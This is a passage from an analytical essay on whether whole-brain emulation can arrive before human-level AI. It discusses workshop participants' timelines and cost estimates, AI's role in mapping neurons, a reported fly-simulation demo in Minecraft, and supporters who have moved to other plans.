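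The plan is clearer than most proposals for reaching human-level AI. It has a list of steps, a price for the largest one, and a way to start with six microscopes and add more if they work. But much of the list is still research. When asked what he would do first with a billion dollars, Dalrymple named two rival ways of labelling proteins, without knowing whether either would work, and later added "Finish the C. elegans upload." Another participant thought the most likely obstacle was that researchers might fail to set up a cycle of experiment, scan and simulation from which they could learn what to try next. Setting up that cycle can't be scheduled in the way that adding microscopes can.

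People who know the field well disagree about how long emulation will take, which suggests that the path to it isn't clear. At the workshop, Aurelia Song, founder of the brain-preservation company Nectome (and listed there under a former name), discussed uploading a human within five years, or by May 2028. Dalrymple hoped to do it before 2040, and Hanson thought the age of emulations could begin "in the next century". Cost estimates also varied. Foresight Institute reports Song's price for scanning a human brain as under $100 million, but Dalrymple credited Song and Andregg with an estimate of about $100 billion, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

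### AI as emulation's engineer

A third group of supporters expects AI to do much of the work. Deep learning systems already trace neurons, and Song proposed that transformers, having learned human language, could also learn to read the brain's structure. If AI systems can also write simulations, run laboratories and design microscopes, emulation might arrive soon after AI, even though it could not have arrived first.

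A recent example comes from *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. On 3 September 2026, the journal Cell published the map of the male fly's nervous system. Two days later, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had connected a simulation of its 166,700 neurons to a fly in the video game Minecraft, with help from GPT-6 Astra. The fly hovered in a glass room, turned and rolled over. The article credits the AI with letting one student do in his spare time work that would have taken a professional team months, including loading the map, adding equations for the neurons and connecting them to the game.

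The demonstration shows that AI can do this software work very quickly, but it provides almost no evidence that the result behaves like a fly. A simulated fly with scrambled wiring might have hovered and turned in much the same way. 新智元 suggests suitable tests, such as scrambling some connections to see whether the flight path changes, silencing some neurons, or altering the room to see whether the fly responds consistently. It reports no results from these tests, and Smith had not yet released his code.

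The slow part was making the map, not the software. The map took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. This was about 0.26 person-years per thousand neurons, compared with 0.24 for the earlier map of a fly's brain. The male fly's mappers had Google's PATHFINDER as well as its older tracing software, but much of the work was probably done before PATHFINDER was ready. AI shortened the final step from months to days but has not yet made much visible difference to the human labour of mapping.

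Dalrymple expected AI to speed up the steps in roughly this order. He thought it had been helping with image processing since about 2017, and would next help to model the brain's activity from its wiring, then to guide the microscopes, and then to engineer them. He put manufacturing and repairing a huge fleet of microscopes last, because automating that would take something close to a superintelligence. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* also warns that good software could worsen the problem of wrong models that fit the data. Biological models have so many adjustable values that an AI could fit one to the data very well even if it left out part of the biology, and somebody would still have to notice which part was missing.

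Proponents who depend on AI in this way give up most of their original reply. Emulation could still come first if AI only helps to trace neurons, because software can do that without general ability. But if emulation needs AI that can run factories and discover what neuroscientists have overlooked, designed AI must already be near or above human level before the emulation is finished. Proponents then need another reason to copy brains, one that doesn't require emulation to come first. Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* gives one in its title. Another is the hope, shared by many at the workshop, that software based on human brains would be safer than other AI.

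### Supporters who have moved on

No leading supporter seems to have publicly renounced the view that brains can be copied by engineering, but supporters no longer expect emulation to arrive before AI. Dalrymple's workshop talk was called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines", yet the organiser of the later discussion estimated that Dalrymple's project would take 15 years and cost about $500 billion. By then Dalrymple was working at ARIA, a British government research agency, on what he called "a completely different plan" with a smaller budget. He didn't say that he had lost faith in uploading, but a 15-year project is hard to justify to someone who expects AI in ten years.

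Jacob Cannell, an independent AI researcher, raised an economic version of the same problem at the workshop. Emulations can pay for themselves as workers only if scanning, imaging and running them costs no more than an AI that does the same work. People who want to copy a particular person, for example to survive their own death, have a reason that doesn't depend on the price of AI. The workshop's voters awarded $3,000 to their favourite project, a survey of ways to scan a brain.
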